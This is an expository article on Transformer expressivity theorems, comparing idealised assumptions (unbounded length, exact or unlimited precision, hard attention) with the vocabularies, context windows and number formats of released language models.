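# Transformer expressivity theorems that assume unbounded inputs, exact computation and unique positions, and how far they apply to finite trained models

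## What an expressivity theorem says, and what a trained Transformer is

A Transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of items and uses an operation called attention to let each position gather information from other positions. Essentially all large language models contain one. An expressivity theorem describes which functions the architecture can compute under some choice of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), whether or not training would find them. Researchers have proved many such theorems since about 2019. Some show that Transformers can approximate any continuous function on sequences as closely as desired, and others that, with enough working space, they can carry out any computer program. These proofs assume resources that no trained model has, so working out what a theorem implies for a real model requires examining both the idealized Transformer and the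 trained one.

### From text to the next token

A Transformer computes its output in a forward pass, one sweep from the input layer to the output layer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) breaks this pass down in the form that most of the theorems use.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a finite vocabulary. Write $w_i$ for the token at position $i$. The input layer turns it into a list of $d$ numbers, a vector, by adding two vectors together:

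$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

WE is the word embedding, which depends only on the token. PE is the positional encoding, which depends only on where the token stands.

Then come the layers, and each has two parts. The attention part multiplies every $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $j$ gets a score from position $i$, the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the key's length: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

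$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, so $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ is a weighted average of the values. The layer multiplies this average by one more matrix and adds the result to $x_i$. If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three scores by ten gives the top position more than 99.99% of the weight, but the other two weights stay above zero, as softmax weights do for any finite gap between scores. A layer runs several of these attention computations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and sums their results.

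The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, applies a second matrix and constant, and adds the result to the original vector. Real models also rescale the vectors between steps (layer normalisation). Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out and warn that it can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it.

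In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, and the output layer turns one final vector into a single probability. In a decoder, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The decoder uses its last vector to score every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and runs again. Today's chatbots are decoders. A decoder's chain of thought consists of the intermediate tokens it generates before its answer, which become part of its input.

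### Why order needs its own signal

Without positional encodings, an encoder cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The attention score between two positions then depends only on the tokens at those positions. If the tokens are reordered, each one still attends to the same tokens with the same scores, so its weighted average is unchanged. The feed-forward part acts on each position separately, so the first layer's output is the old output in the new order, and the same argument applies to every later layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves the result by this induction.

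So the encoder computes the same vector for "dog" in both sentences, and likewise for "man". If it classifies a sentence using the vector of a special marker token at the front, as some classifiers do, the result cannot depend on word order. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this using multisets, which are unordered collections that can contain repeats.

This limitation applies only partly to a decoder, because its mask lets each position attend to a different stretch of the text. With more than one layer, that difference can carry information about order.

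### Recognising a language

Theorists mostly compare Transformers with other models of computation using yes-or-no questions about whether a string belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A Transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. It accepts a string when its output probability is at least one half. Two standard test languages use only the symbols 0 and 1. PARITY contains the strings with an odd number of 1s, and MAJORITY contains those with more 1s than 0s.

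Expressivity theory needs to allow strings of any length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that a cap on length makes every language finite, and many of the classes that theorists want to tell apart become the same.

The usual yardsticks come from circuits, networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. Two classes of circuit family recur throughout the literature:

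- **AC0** contains the languages that circuit families can recognise with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates of any number of inputs, if the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. Neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in it.
- **TC0** allows the same circuits to use majority gates too, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. That brings in PARITY and MAJORITY, along with sorting and integer multiplication.

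Transformers fit naturally because they also have a fixed number of layers and do a lot of work in parallel within each one.

### "For every length there are weights"

Most positive results are existence theorems, which state that for every function $f$ in some class, there are weights with which a Transformer computes $f$. For continuous functions, the theorems guarantee only an approximation. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) calls a Transformer a universal approximator of a class if, for every $f$ in the class and every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there are weights that keep the output within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$ for all $x$ in a compact domain (roughly, a closed region of limited size). The weights may differ for each function and tolerance, and the definition doesn't include a method for finding them.

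The input length $n$ has to go somewhere in such a sentence, and its place matters a great deal. Compare:

- There are weights such that, for every length $n$, the model is right on all inputs of length $n$.
- For every length $n$, there are weights such that the model is right on all inputs of length $n$.

The weaker of these claims can be true when the stronger is false. Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must accept a string of $n$ ones exactly when program $n$ eventually halts. If the weights may change with $n$, suitable weights always exist. There is only one string of $n$ ones to judge, so either a model that always accepts or one that always rejects gets it right, even if nobody knows which. But no single set of weights works for every length, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed number format is a computer program that always returns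 an answer, and Turing proved that no such program can decide which programs halt.

Strobl and colleagues make the same point about circuits. A circuit family can recognise any language whose strings consist only of 1s, even an undecidable one, because the circuit for each input length can be chosen independently. Theorists therefore often add a uniformity condition, which requires that a simple program can produce the circuit for length $n$ when given $n$.

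In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) call a single model that must serve all lengths a fixed system, and a collection of models that grows with the input a scaling family. They also use the comparison with circuits. Savage proved in 1972 that if a program decides a language in time $T(n)$, then for each $n$ some circuit with on the order of $T(n)^2$ gates decides it for inputs of length $n$. No single one of those circuits is a general-purpose computer, and much of the argument over Turing-completeness proofs is about whether the same is true of Transformers.

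The dependence on the input length $n$ is often easy to miss. A proof may use the positional code $i/n$, which requires knowing the total length in advance, or give each number slightly more precision as the input grows. In some constructions the weights also change with $n$. Strobl and colleagues consider this a stronger dependence, since one would have to learn a different model for each maximum length, and stronger still when the number of weights grows too.

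### The idealised model and the deployed one

Companies that release their models' weights often publish the relevant figures. MiniMax (2026) describes its M2 series, DeepSeek (2026) describes its V4 series, and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters.

| | In the theorems | In released models |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | All real vectors, or a finite alphabet | 200,064 tokens (MiniMax-M2), 196,608 (Solar Open 2) |
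| Length | Any finite length | 192,000 tokens (MiniMax-M2), about a million (DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2) |
| Precision | Exact real or rational numbers, or a number of bits that grows with the input | 4 to 16 bits for many of the stored numbers (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Attention | Often hard: all weight on the highest-scoring position or positions | Softmax, sometimes over a preselected subset, sometimes mixed with other mechanisms |
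| Positions | A distinct, exact code for every index, such as $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ together | Rotary encodings (MiniMax-M2, DeepSeek-V4), none (Solar Open 2) |

A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so there are finitely many functions it could compute, although both numbers are extremely large. Theorists know this but still allow inputs of any length, as textbooks do for finite automata. One defence is that context windows keep growing. Strobl and colleagues cited a window of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, and windows of a million tokens are now common.

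Numerical precision has decreased. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its feed-forward weights (its "routed experts") in a four-bit format, which can distinguish at most sixteen values. It stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens at eight bits per number, except in the dimensions that carry position, which use sixteen.

The contrast is less clear for attention than it used to be. Hard attention is an idealisation, but DeepSeek-V4 makes a hard selection in some of its layers. It merges neighbouring tokens into compressed blocks, keeps only the $k$ blocks with the best scores, and applies softmax to those and a few recent tokens. This is still far from selecting a single position. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026 and finds that nine combine different attention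 mechanisms. Several of these include linear attention, which compresses past tokens into a state of fixed size instead of keeping each one separately. All eleven keep some way to look up individual tokens. Strictly speaking, a theorem about pure softmax Transformers does not cover a model with linear-attention layers unless someone extends the proof.

Solar Open 2 is an example of why that matters for positions. It has no positional encoding. Its linear-attention layers process tokens one after another, so their outputs depend on token order, and its softmax layers get position information from those outputs. The more common rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them.

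### Why "some can" and "none can" age differently

Suppose a theorem assumes that Transformers have unlimited precision. If the theorem is that some Transformer computes $f$, the weights in the proof may need all that precision, and perhaps no real model comes close to computing $f$. If the theorem is that no Transformer computes $f$, it usually covers real models too, because a model with unlimited precision could do whatever they do. In general, more permissive assumptions weaken a theorem that some Transformer can compute a function and strengthen a theorem that none can. More restrictive assumptions do the reverse.

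This only works if the idealised models include the real ones, and that needs checking for each assumption. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that no one-layer Transformer of modest width can follow a pointer, that is, read a position number from the first token and report the token at that position. The output position has to blend all the tokens into one average before it has received the position number. The theorem holds even with infinite precision, but it doesn't cover models with two or more layers.

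Kolaitis and Sengupta report a theorem that hard-attention encoders, whose attention selects exactly one position, recognise only languages in AC0, even with rational numbers of arbitrary precision. This excludes MAJORITY, which softmax encoders can recognise because averaging lets them count, so the idealised model here is weaker than the one it stands for. The theorem is still useful for some softmax models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports a result by Jerad and colleagues that limits on these hard-attention models carry over to softmax models with fixed precision.

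The impossibility proofs in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) show that models which compute with real numbers can make only limited use of their infinite precision. Their operations don't include rounding, but hardware rounds constantly, so in principle rounding could let a deployed model do something an exact one cannot. The paper responds that engineers routinely train models at higher precision and then reduce the number of bits without catastrophic loss of accuracy. That is decent evidence about the models people train, but it doesn't rule out weights built by hand to exploit rounding.

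Precision is a property of a model, whereas input length is mostly a requirement in the theorem. A proof that one fixed model is correct at every length guarantees more than any user needs. Even if no fixed model is correct at every length, one could still be correct on every input that fits in its window.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a fixed softmax decoder with rotary positions and unlimited precision. Changing one token of an input of length $n$, anywhere except at the end, moves the output scores by at most $C(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ depends only on the model. This is because the attention scores of a fixed model stay within a fixed range however long the input is, so softmax can give any one position only about $1/n$ of the attention. If the model must choose each token by some fixed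 margin over the runner-up, then past a certain length, two inputs that differ in a single digit must produce the same output. Such a model therefore cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length at any precision, even with chain of thought.

But the failure may occur only at lengths no one will use. For a two-layer model with $C = 1$, the bound at a million tokens is about 0.00001, which is tight enough to matter. MiniMax-M2 has 62 layers, and at its full window of 192,000 tokens the factor $(\ln n)^{61}$ exceeds $10^{66}$, so the bound rules out nothing unless $C$ is extremely small.

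## Universal approximation when the inputs are real vectors

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved the first universal approximation theorem for Transformers. In this theorem, a token can be any vector of $d$ real numbers rather than an item from a finite vocabulary, so an input of $n$ tokens is a $d \times n$ matrix. Transformers can approximate every continuous function from such matrices to matrices of the same size, provided the inputs come from a compact domain. A compact domain is bounded, but it usually still contains infinitely many possible tokens.

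### The theorem and its error measure

Fix a length $n$, a compact domain $D$, a continuous function $f$ on it and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Then some Transformer $g$, with position codes chosen for the purpose, satisfies

$$\left(\int_D \|f(X) - g(X)\|^2 \, dX\right)^{1/2} \le \epsilon$$

The theorem holds for squared error and for any other power from 1 upwards. Each layer of $g$ has two attention heads, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, and a feed-forward part with four hidden units. These sizes stay the same whatever $n$, $d$ and $\epsilon$ are, and only the number of layers grows.

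The integral adds up the error over the whole domain, so $g$ may be badly wrong on a region if its volume is small enough. A single input has no volume, so the theorem doesn't bound the error at any particular input. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys a later result that bounds the worst error anywhere in the domain. It also lists versions that need only one attention layer, and others in which the number of connections between tokens grows only in proportion to $n$.

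Without position codes, the theorem covers only permutation-equivariant functions, for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. In exact arithmetic, a Transformer with neither position codes nor a mask can compute only such functions, for the same reason that it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

### How the proof works

Suppose every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The position codes add 0 to every coordinate of the first token, 1 to every coordinate of the second, and so on up to $n-1$ for the last. Identical tokens at different positions then lie in different regions.

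The proof next divides each coordinate into intervals of width $\delta$, which cuts the domain into a grid of cells. A continuous function on a compact domain is uniformly continuous, so a single small enough $\delta$ keeps $f$ nearly constant inside every cell. The proof therefore replaces $f$ with a function that is exactly constant on each cell, and a stack of feed-forward layers rounds every coordinate down to the grid.

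The feed-forward layers process each token separately, so a token's vector must encode the whole sequence before they can produce the right output for it. Averaging the tokens isn't enough, since 0.2 and 0.6 have the same average as 0.3 and 0.5. The proof by Yun and colleagues requires a "contextual mapping", which gives every token in every grid sequence a number that no token in any other sequence shares.

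The construction uses an attention layer that moves only the tokens with one chosen grid value. The score between a token with value $z$ and a token with value $z'$ is $z'(z-b)$, for a threshold $b$. If $z$ is above $b$, the largest value in the sequence gets the highest score, and if $z$ is below $b$, the smallest does. The layer then subtracts the output of a second head with a slightly higher threshold. Tokens between the two thresholds receive the difference between the largest and smallest values in the sequence, and all other tokens receive zero.

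An example with numbers shows why this is enough. Take two tokens of one number each, 0.2 and 0.5, on a grid of width 0.1, and leave the position codes aside for now. The layers work through the grid values from lowest to highest, each time adding ten times the gap:

- At 0.2, the gap is 0.3, so the first token becomes $0.2 + 10 \times 0.3 = 3.2$.
- At 0.5, the largest value is now 3.2 and the smallest is 0.5, so the second token becomes $0.5 + 10 \times 2.7 = 27.5$.

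The number 27.5 determines both tokens. It equals 0.5 plus 90 times the original gap, and 90 times any gap on this grid is a multiple of 9. So the 27 gives a gap of 0.3, and the remainder gives the second token, 0.5. One more attention layer adds a thousand times the largest value to both tokens, giving 27,503.2 and 27,527.5. No other pair of grid values leads to either number. With position codes, the sequence 0.2, 0.5 starts as 0.2, 1.5, while the reverse order starts as 0.5, 1.2, so the two orders end up with different final values. For tokens with several coordinates, the proof first packs the coordinates into one number, like digits.

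The feed-forward layers in the last stack act as a look-up table, with each layer handling a single code. If a token's number lies within $\delta/2$ of that code, the layer replaces the token's vector with the corresponding output of $f$; otherwise it leaves the vector unchanged.

So far, the proof has used attention that puts all its weight on the largest or smallest value, and feed-forward layers that compute functions with jumps. The last step multiplies the attention scores by a very large constant, which brings softmax arbitrarily close to this hard selection, and approximates each jump with steep ramps.

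### What the construction costs

The table needs one layer for each token of each possible grid sequence, or about $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers. For ten tokens of ten numbers each and a grid of width 0.1, that is $10^{101}$ layers. If $f$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, $\delta$ has to be roughly $\epsilon/K$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of layers by about $2^{dn}$, which is around $10^{30}$ in this small example. A cleverer proof would not help much because, as Yun and colleagues point out, a function known only to be continuous can take essentially unrelated values in different cells, so any network that approximates all such functions has to store all those values.

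In the same example without position codes, the tokens' codes are around $10^{209}$ or larger, but the codes of two tokens in one sequence may differ by only about $10^{20}$. Telling them apart takes roughly 190 significant digits, and double precision keeps about 16.

The proof depends on compactness. The domain contains infinitely many possible tokens, but the grid reduces them to $(1/\delta)^d$ representatives, which serve as a finite vocabulary. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the grid would have infinitely many cells and the look-up table would be infinite.

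Yun and colleagues doubt that a Transformer of fixed depth computes contextual mappings exactly. They trained versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, with layers that need less computation in place of attention, and measured how often each version filled in a hidden word correctly. Plain averaging reached 28%, two kinds of layer that mix tokens with fixed weights reached 59% and 60%, and ordinary attention reached 63%. These results suggest that it matters a lot to mix tokens in a way that preserves differences between contexts. They are little evidence for the particular mechanism in the proof, since the two fixed-weight layers do not compute contextual mappings either.

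### One set of weights for any number of tokens

The network in this proof works for only one input length $n$, because its depth and position codes both depend on $n$. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, removed that dependence by treating the context as a probability distribution that gives each of the $n$ tokens probability $1/n$. This distribution specifies which vectors occur and in what proportions, but not $n$ itself. Unmasked softmax attention is a weighted average under this distribution, so the same formula works for any number of tokens, and even for a continuous distribution with infinitely many.

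Their theorem concerns functions that take a context distribution and one token and return $d'$ numbers. If the function is continuous and the tokens come from a compact domain, then for every $\epsilon > 0$ a single Transformer approximates it to within $\epsilon$ on every context and every token. However small $\epsilon$ is, the vectors inside the model need at most $d + 3d'$ coordinates, and each layer needs at most $d'$ heads. The proof does not bound the size of the feed-forward parts.

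Continuity is a stricter requirement here than it was for a fixed length. Two contexts are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a lot of probability a short way or a little probability a long way. The average of the tokens is continuous in this sense, but the maximum is not. In a context of a million tokens, a single outlier carries a millionth of the probability, so adding it barely changes the distribution, yet it can change the maximum completely. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' result that the influence of one token on a fixed softmax decoder shrinks roughly like $1/n$.

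Decoders need a further assumption about how the context changes over time, because a masked model depends on token order. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) found the exact condition for decoders in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. They place token $i$ of $n$ at time $i/n$ and give the model $i/n$ as an extra coordinate. Two things must then hold.

The first concerns the inputs. One function $\omega$, which falls to zero at zero, limits how far apart any two tokens can be:

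$$\|z_i - z_j\| \le \omega\!\left(\frac{|i-j|}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, neighbouring tokens must move closer together, as successive readings of a thermometer do when someone takes them more often.

The other concerns the target, which is a family of functions $F_n$, one for each length, each continuous and each using only the tokens so far. Write $\mathcal{I}_n$ for the operation that joins $n$ points into a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The family extends continuously if there is one continuous function $F_\infty$ from curves to curves such that

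$$\sup_{z}\, \|\mathcal{I}_n F_n(z) - F_\infty(\mathcal{I}_n z)\|_\infty \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The running total $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \le i} g(z_j)$, with $g$ continuous, qualifies because it approaches an integral as $n$ grows. A function that returns 1 when $n$ is even and 0 when $n$ is odd does not qualify because it has no limit.

Under these conditions, a decoder with one attention block and one feed-forward network stays within $\epsilon$ of the target at every position of every input, whatever the input's length. Conversely, if the family has no continuous extension, no fixed Transformer of any finite depth can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy at all lengths. The construction keeps the attention scores within a fixed range at every length, so it doesn't need the ever-sharper attention that Yun and colleagues use.

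It matters where position enters the model. Furuya and colleagues prove that if position affects only the attention scores, no model can output the clock $i/n$ with a worst-case error below one half, even if it knows the total length. When all the tokens are equal, every value vector is the same, so every weighted average is the same whatever the weights. The model must then give the same output at every position, and its best choice is one half. Rotary encodings also affect only the scores, but deployed models can often avoid this limit because a special token at the start of the text makes the value vectors differ.

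The theorem holds for "every length" only in the sense that a longer sequence samples the same stretch of time more finely. It therefore suits sensor data much better than text, where a longer input contains more words. Furuya and colleagues checked how well real data fit this assumption by measuring the largest jump between tokens a given distance apart and fitting a slope on logarithmic axes. A slope near zero means that adjacent tokens can differ as much as distant ones. Weather recordings passed through a pretrained time-series model gave a slope of about 0.34, which fell to 0.005 after the researchers shuffled the readings. Text embeddings gave about 0.012. The text result is limited to the scales they measured and one model's input embeddings, but it gives no reason to think that the theorem covers language.

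The guaranteed error also falls slowly as parameters are added. With $P$ parameters and the mildest smoothness condition that their theory treats as standard, it shrinks like $(\log\log P/\log P)^{1/(d+2)}$. When each token is a vector of two numbers ($d=2$), squaring the number of parameters lowers this bound by at most about 16%.

### Numbers in place of letters

All the theorems so far assume bounded inputs. Bergsträßer, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped that limit in *The Power of Hard Attention Transformers on Data Sequences* and required exact yes-or-no answers instead of approximations. Their tokens are rational numbers of any size, or short lists of them. Their models are encoders with unique hard attention, in which each position copies from the position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position if scores tie.

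Hard-attention encoders without position codes recognise only regular languages when the input is a string of letters. Regular languages are those that a machine with finitely many internal states can check in one pass from left to right. The usual counterpart for sequences of numbers is a finite-state machine that can also test each number against an arithmetic condition before it moves to the next state. Hard-attention encoders can recognise properties of number sequences that no such machine can check.

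One example from the paper is the set of sequences in which each number is more than double the one before. A finite-state machine fails because it would have to remember the previous number, and there are infinitely many of those. For positive numbers, the condition is the same as requiring every number to be less than half of every later one, which two attention layers can check:

1. The input ends with a marker. Every number carries a flag of 1, and the marker carries a flag of 0. A mask allows each position to attend only to later ones.
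2. In the first layer, the score from a number $r_i$ to a later number $r_j$ is $2r_i - r_j$, and the score to the marker is 0. If every later number is more than twice $r_i$, all their scores are negative, and the marker wins. Otherwise some number wins. Each position copies the winner's flag.
3. In the second layer, each position attends to the highest flag after it. The encoder accepts if the first position finds no 1, either in its own result or in any later one.

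For 1, 3, 7, the first number gives 3 and 7 scores of −1 and −5, and the second number gives 7 a score of −1. The marker scores higher in both cases, so the encoder accepts. For 1, 3, 5, the second number gives 5 a score of $6 - 5 = 1$, which is higher than the marker's score, so the encoder rejects.

The trick depends on exact comparison. It must accept the pair 3 and 6.000001 and reject the pair 3 and 6, although their scores differ by only a millionth. Hard attention gives all its weight to the higher score, however small the gap, whereas softmax would split its weight almost evenly.

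These encoders are confined to AC0 when their inputs are strings, but with numbers as inputs they can go beyond AC0 while staying inside TC0. The proof that they can leave AC0 needs only one token. Deciding whether $ab > c$, for whole numbers written in binary, is as hard as any problem in TC0. For positive $b$, $ab > c$ exactly when $a > c/b$, so a model given the pair $(a, c/b)$ can decide the question by comparing the two entries, which takes one subtraction. The extra power comes from counting an exact operation on numbers with any number of digits as a single step, not from attention.

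Encoders with real weights can also recognize languages that encoders with rational weights cannot. For any real number $r$, some encoder accepts exactly the sequences whose first number exceeds $r$. Each $r$ gives a different language, so there are uncountably many of these languages, but only countably many encoders have rational weights. This argument fails over a finite alphabet, where varying $r$ gives only finitely many languages.

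### Limits on unlimited precision

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* shows that a Transformer can't compute every function, even with real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. Storing a complete table of answers in the digits of one weight doesn't remove this limit. The proof applies to ordinary softmax models with any number of layers.

VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no classifiers is. The family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some classifier in the family produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For example, the classifiers that accept a number when it exceeds some threshold $c$ have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number either way, but no threshold accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger.

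If a Transformer's layers, heads and width are fixed and its weights can take any real values, its VC dimension on inputs of length $n$ is at most of order $n^4$. The best lower bound is of order $n$. Computing every yes-or-no function on binary strings of length $n$ would require a VC dimension of $2^n$, which exceeds this upper bound when $n$ is large. So for large $n$, no choice of weights, however precise, lets a Transformer of fixed size compute all of these functions. This undercuts a 2022 argument by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith that a Transformer with rational values can decide any language by packing the whole string into one number and leaving the decision to a feed-forward network.

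The bound follows from the fact that, for a given input, the model's answer is a function of its weights built from polynomials and exponentials. The solutions of equations of this kind form a limited number of connected pieces, which limits how many different labellings the weights can produce.

The VC dimension bound also limits which functions a Transformer can compute among those that depend only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts grows like $n^5$ (it is already about 97 million at length 100). Each combination occurs in some input, and a function of the counts can label those inputs in any way, so the class of these functions has a VC dimension of order $n^5$. For large $n$ this exceeds the $n^4$ bound for Transformers of a given size, so some of these functions are beyond any such Transformer, even if its weights may change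 with the length. The argument doesn't identify a specific one. With one symbol, a single Transformer can compute any given function of the count at every length. With two symbols, a Transformer can compute any function of the counts if it has suitable position codes for each length and function. These results don't settle the cases of three, four and five symbols.

The paper also shows that a trained Transformer can use only limited precision in a real-valued input. Suppose one of its $n$ inputs is a real number between 0 and 1, and the model must output that number's $k$-th binary digit. The numbers whose $k$-th digit is 1 form $2^{k-1}$ separate intervals, but the set of numbers for which the model outputs 1 has at most about $2^{Cn^4}$ pieces, where the constant $C$ depends on the model. If $k$ grows faster than $n^4$, the model therefore fails once $n$ is large enough.

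A Transformer with infinitely precise weights can still recognise a language that no computer program can decide. Chaitin's constant is the probability that a randomly generated program halts, and no program can compute its digits. Some real-valued Transformer recognises the binary strings whose proportion of 1s lies below this constant, because the constant can be one of its weights. A program can eventually confirm any string in this language, but no program can always tell when a string is not in it. Fixing a Transformer's size therefore limits how many functions its weights can produce, but it doesn't ensure that each of those functions is computable.

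The paper also treats part of the input as adjustable weights to bound what one trained model can do. The bound is of order $n^6$, but no language over a finite alphabet exceeds order $n$ on this measure, so the bound excludes nothing when the tokens come from a finite vocabulary.

### Exact functions in rounded arithmetic

Computers store a number as a sign, a power of two and a fixed number of binary digits called the mantissa, and they round after every operation. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) ask what Transformers can compute under those rules. Because there are only finitely many such numbers, they can ask whether a Transformer computes a function exactly instead of approximately.

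Let the format have $p$ mantissa bits. If $n \le 6 \cdot 2^p - 2$, then for every permutation-equivariant function on $n$ floating-point tokens there is a Transformer without position codes that computes it with no error at all. If $n \ge 9 \cdot 2^p$, some of these functions are out of reach for every such Transformer. In common formats the thresholds are:

| Format | Mantissa bits | All such functions exact up to | Some impossible from |
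|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 2 | 22 tokens | 36 tokens |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 3 | 46 tokens | 72 tokens |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 766 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| Half precision | 10 | 6,142 tokens | 9,216 tokens |
| Single precision | 23 | about 50 million | about 75 million |

The thresholds come from counting. To compute a function that ignores order, the construction counts how often each possible token occurs by adding a number slightly above 1 for each occurrence. With three mantissa bits, the running total stops at 32 after 23 additions, because 32 plus a little over 1 rounds back to 32. The model can therefore count exactly up to 22 but cannot distinguish higher counts. This is enough for sequences of up to 46 tokens, because at most one kind of token can occur more than 23 times, and the model gets that count by subtracting the other counts from the length.

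Beyond the upper threshold, the same stalling destroys information. With three mantissa bits, for example, 24 copies of one token followed by 48 of another differ in only one position from 23 copies followed by 49. At every other position, every Transformer gives the same output for both inputs.

These results assume that the machine adds from left to right and rounds each partial sum to the storage format. Real systems often sum in parallel blocks and keep partial sums at higher precision, so the exact thresholds wouldn't apply to them. The construction is also as impractical as Yun and colleagues' look-up table, because it keeps a separate count for every possible token vector and its size grows polynomially with the number of values in the format.

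Rounding also breaks the symmetry that limits unmasked Transformers in exact arithmetic, because the sum of three or more floating-point numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. With three mantissa bits, adding 1.125, 1.25 and 1.25 from left to right gives 3.75, but starting with the two 1.25s gives 3.5. Park and colleagues build an attention layer that uses this to detect which of three different tokens comes last. Repeating the test for every triple recovers the order of the whole sequence, except for the order of the first two tokens, which stay interchangeable because $a + b$ and $b + a$ always round to the same number. So if all the tokens are different, floating-point Transformers without position codes can compute exactly every function that respects this swap. With suitable weights, such an encoder could tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but never from "bites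 dog man". The VC-dimension bounds leave open whether a model can use rounding to do something impossible in exact arithmetic, and this hand-built construction is a case where one does.

Without position codes, a Transformer still gives equal tokens equal outputs wherever they appear, so it needs these codes to compute a function that treats two copies of a word differently. The codes are usually added to the token vectors, but in rounded arithmetic this makes some different inputs identical before the first layer, because for any nonzero code there are two different numbers that round to the same result once the code is added. Giving the position its own coordinate avoids this. All the tokens are then different, and a floating-point Transformer can compute every function of the sequence exactly.

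## What changes when the inputs come from a finite vocabulary

The previous theorems allow infinitely many inputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $N$ tokens has only $V^N$ possible inputs of full length. Yun and colleagues had to round real vectors to a grid before they could build a look-up table. Tokens are already discrete, so a large enough table can represent any function of the input exactly, without rounding.

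For yes-or-no questions, a good approximation is as useful as an exact answer. If a model's output is within 0.1 of the right answer (0 or 1) on every input, comparing it with one half always gives the right answer. This requires a theorem that bounds the worst-case error. Yun and colleagues' original theorem doesn't, so a model could satisfy it and still be wrong on every sequence of real tokens.

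With a finite vocabulary and a finite window, every function $f$ can be computed by some Transformer. Knowing that such a Transformer exists is therefore uninformative about $f$ unless we also limit the model's size.

### Counting functions against bits

If each of the $V^N$ inputs can be answered yes or no, there are $2^{V^N}$ possible functions. A model whose weights occupy $b$ bits in total has $2^b$ possible settings, each of which computes one function, so it can compute every function only if $b$ is at least $V^N$. Even a shortfall of ten bits limits the model to at most 1 in 1,024 of these functions.

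For a vocabulary of 50,000, the numbers grow very quickly:

- There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so most yes-or-no functions of two tokens need about 2.5 billion bits. About 156 million 16-bit weights hold that many.
- There are $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible triples, and most functions of three tokens need that many bits. A trillion 16-bit weights hold $1.6 \times 10^{13}$, about an eighth of what is needed.

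If the answer is itself a token, both figures go up by a factor of about 16.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) made this argument before Transformers existed. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, they counted the functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs and concluded that a typical one takes $2^n$ bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once $n$ passes 260.

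Some theorems appear to need fewer parameters than a count of bits would suggest. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a Transformer can memorise the labels of $K$ inputs with only about $\sqrt{K}$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But $K$ arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain $K$ bits, so each parameter has to store about $\sqrt{K}$ bits. For all pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that means roughly 50,000 parameters with 50,000 bits each.

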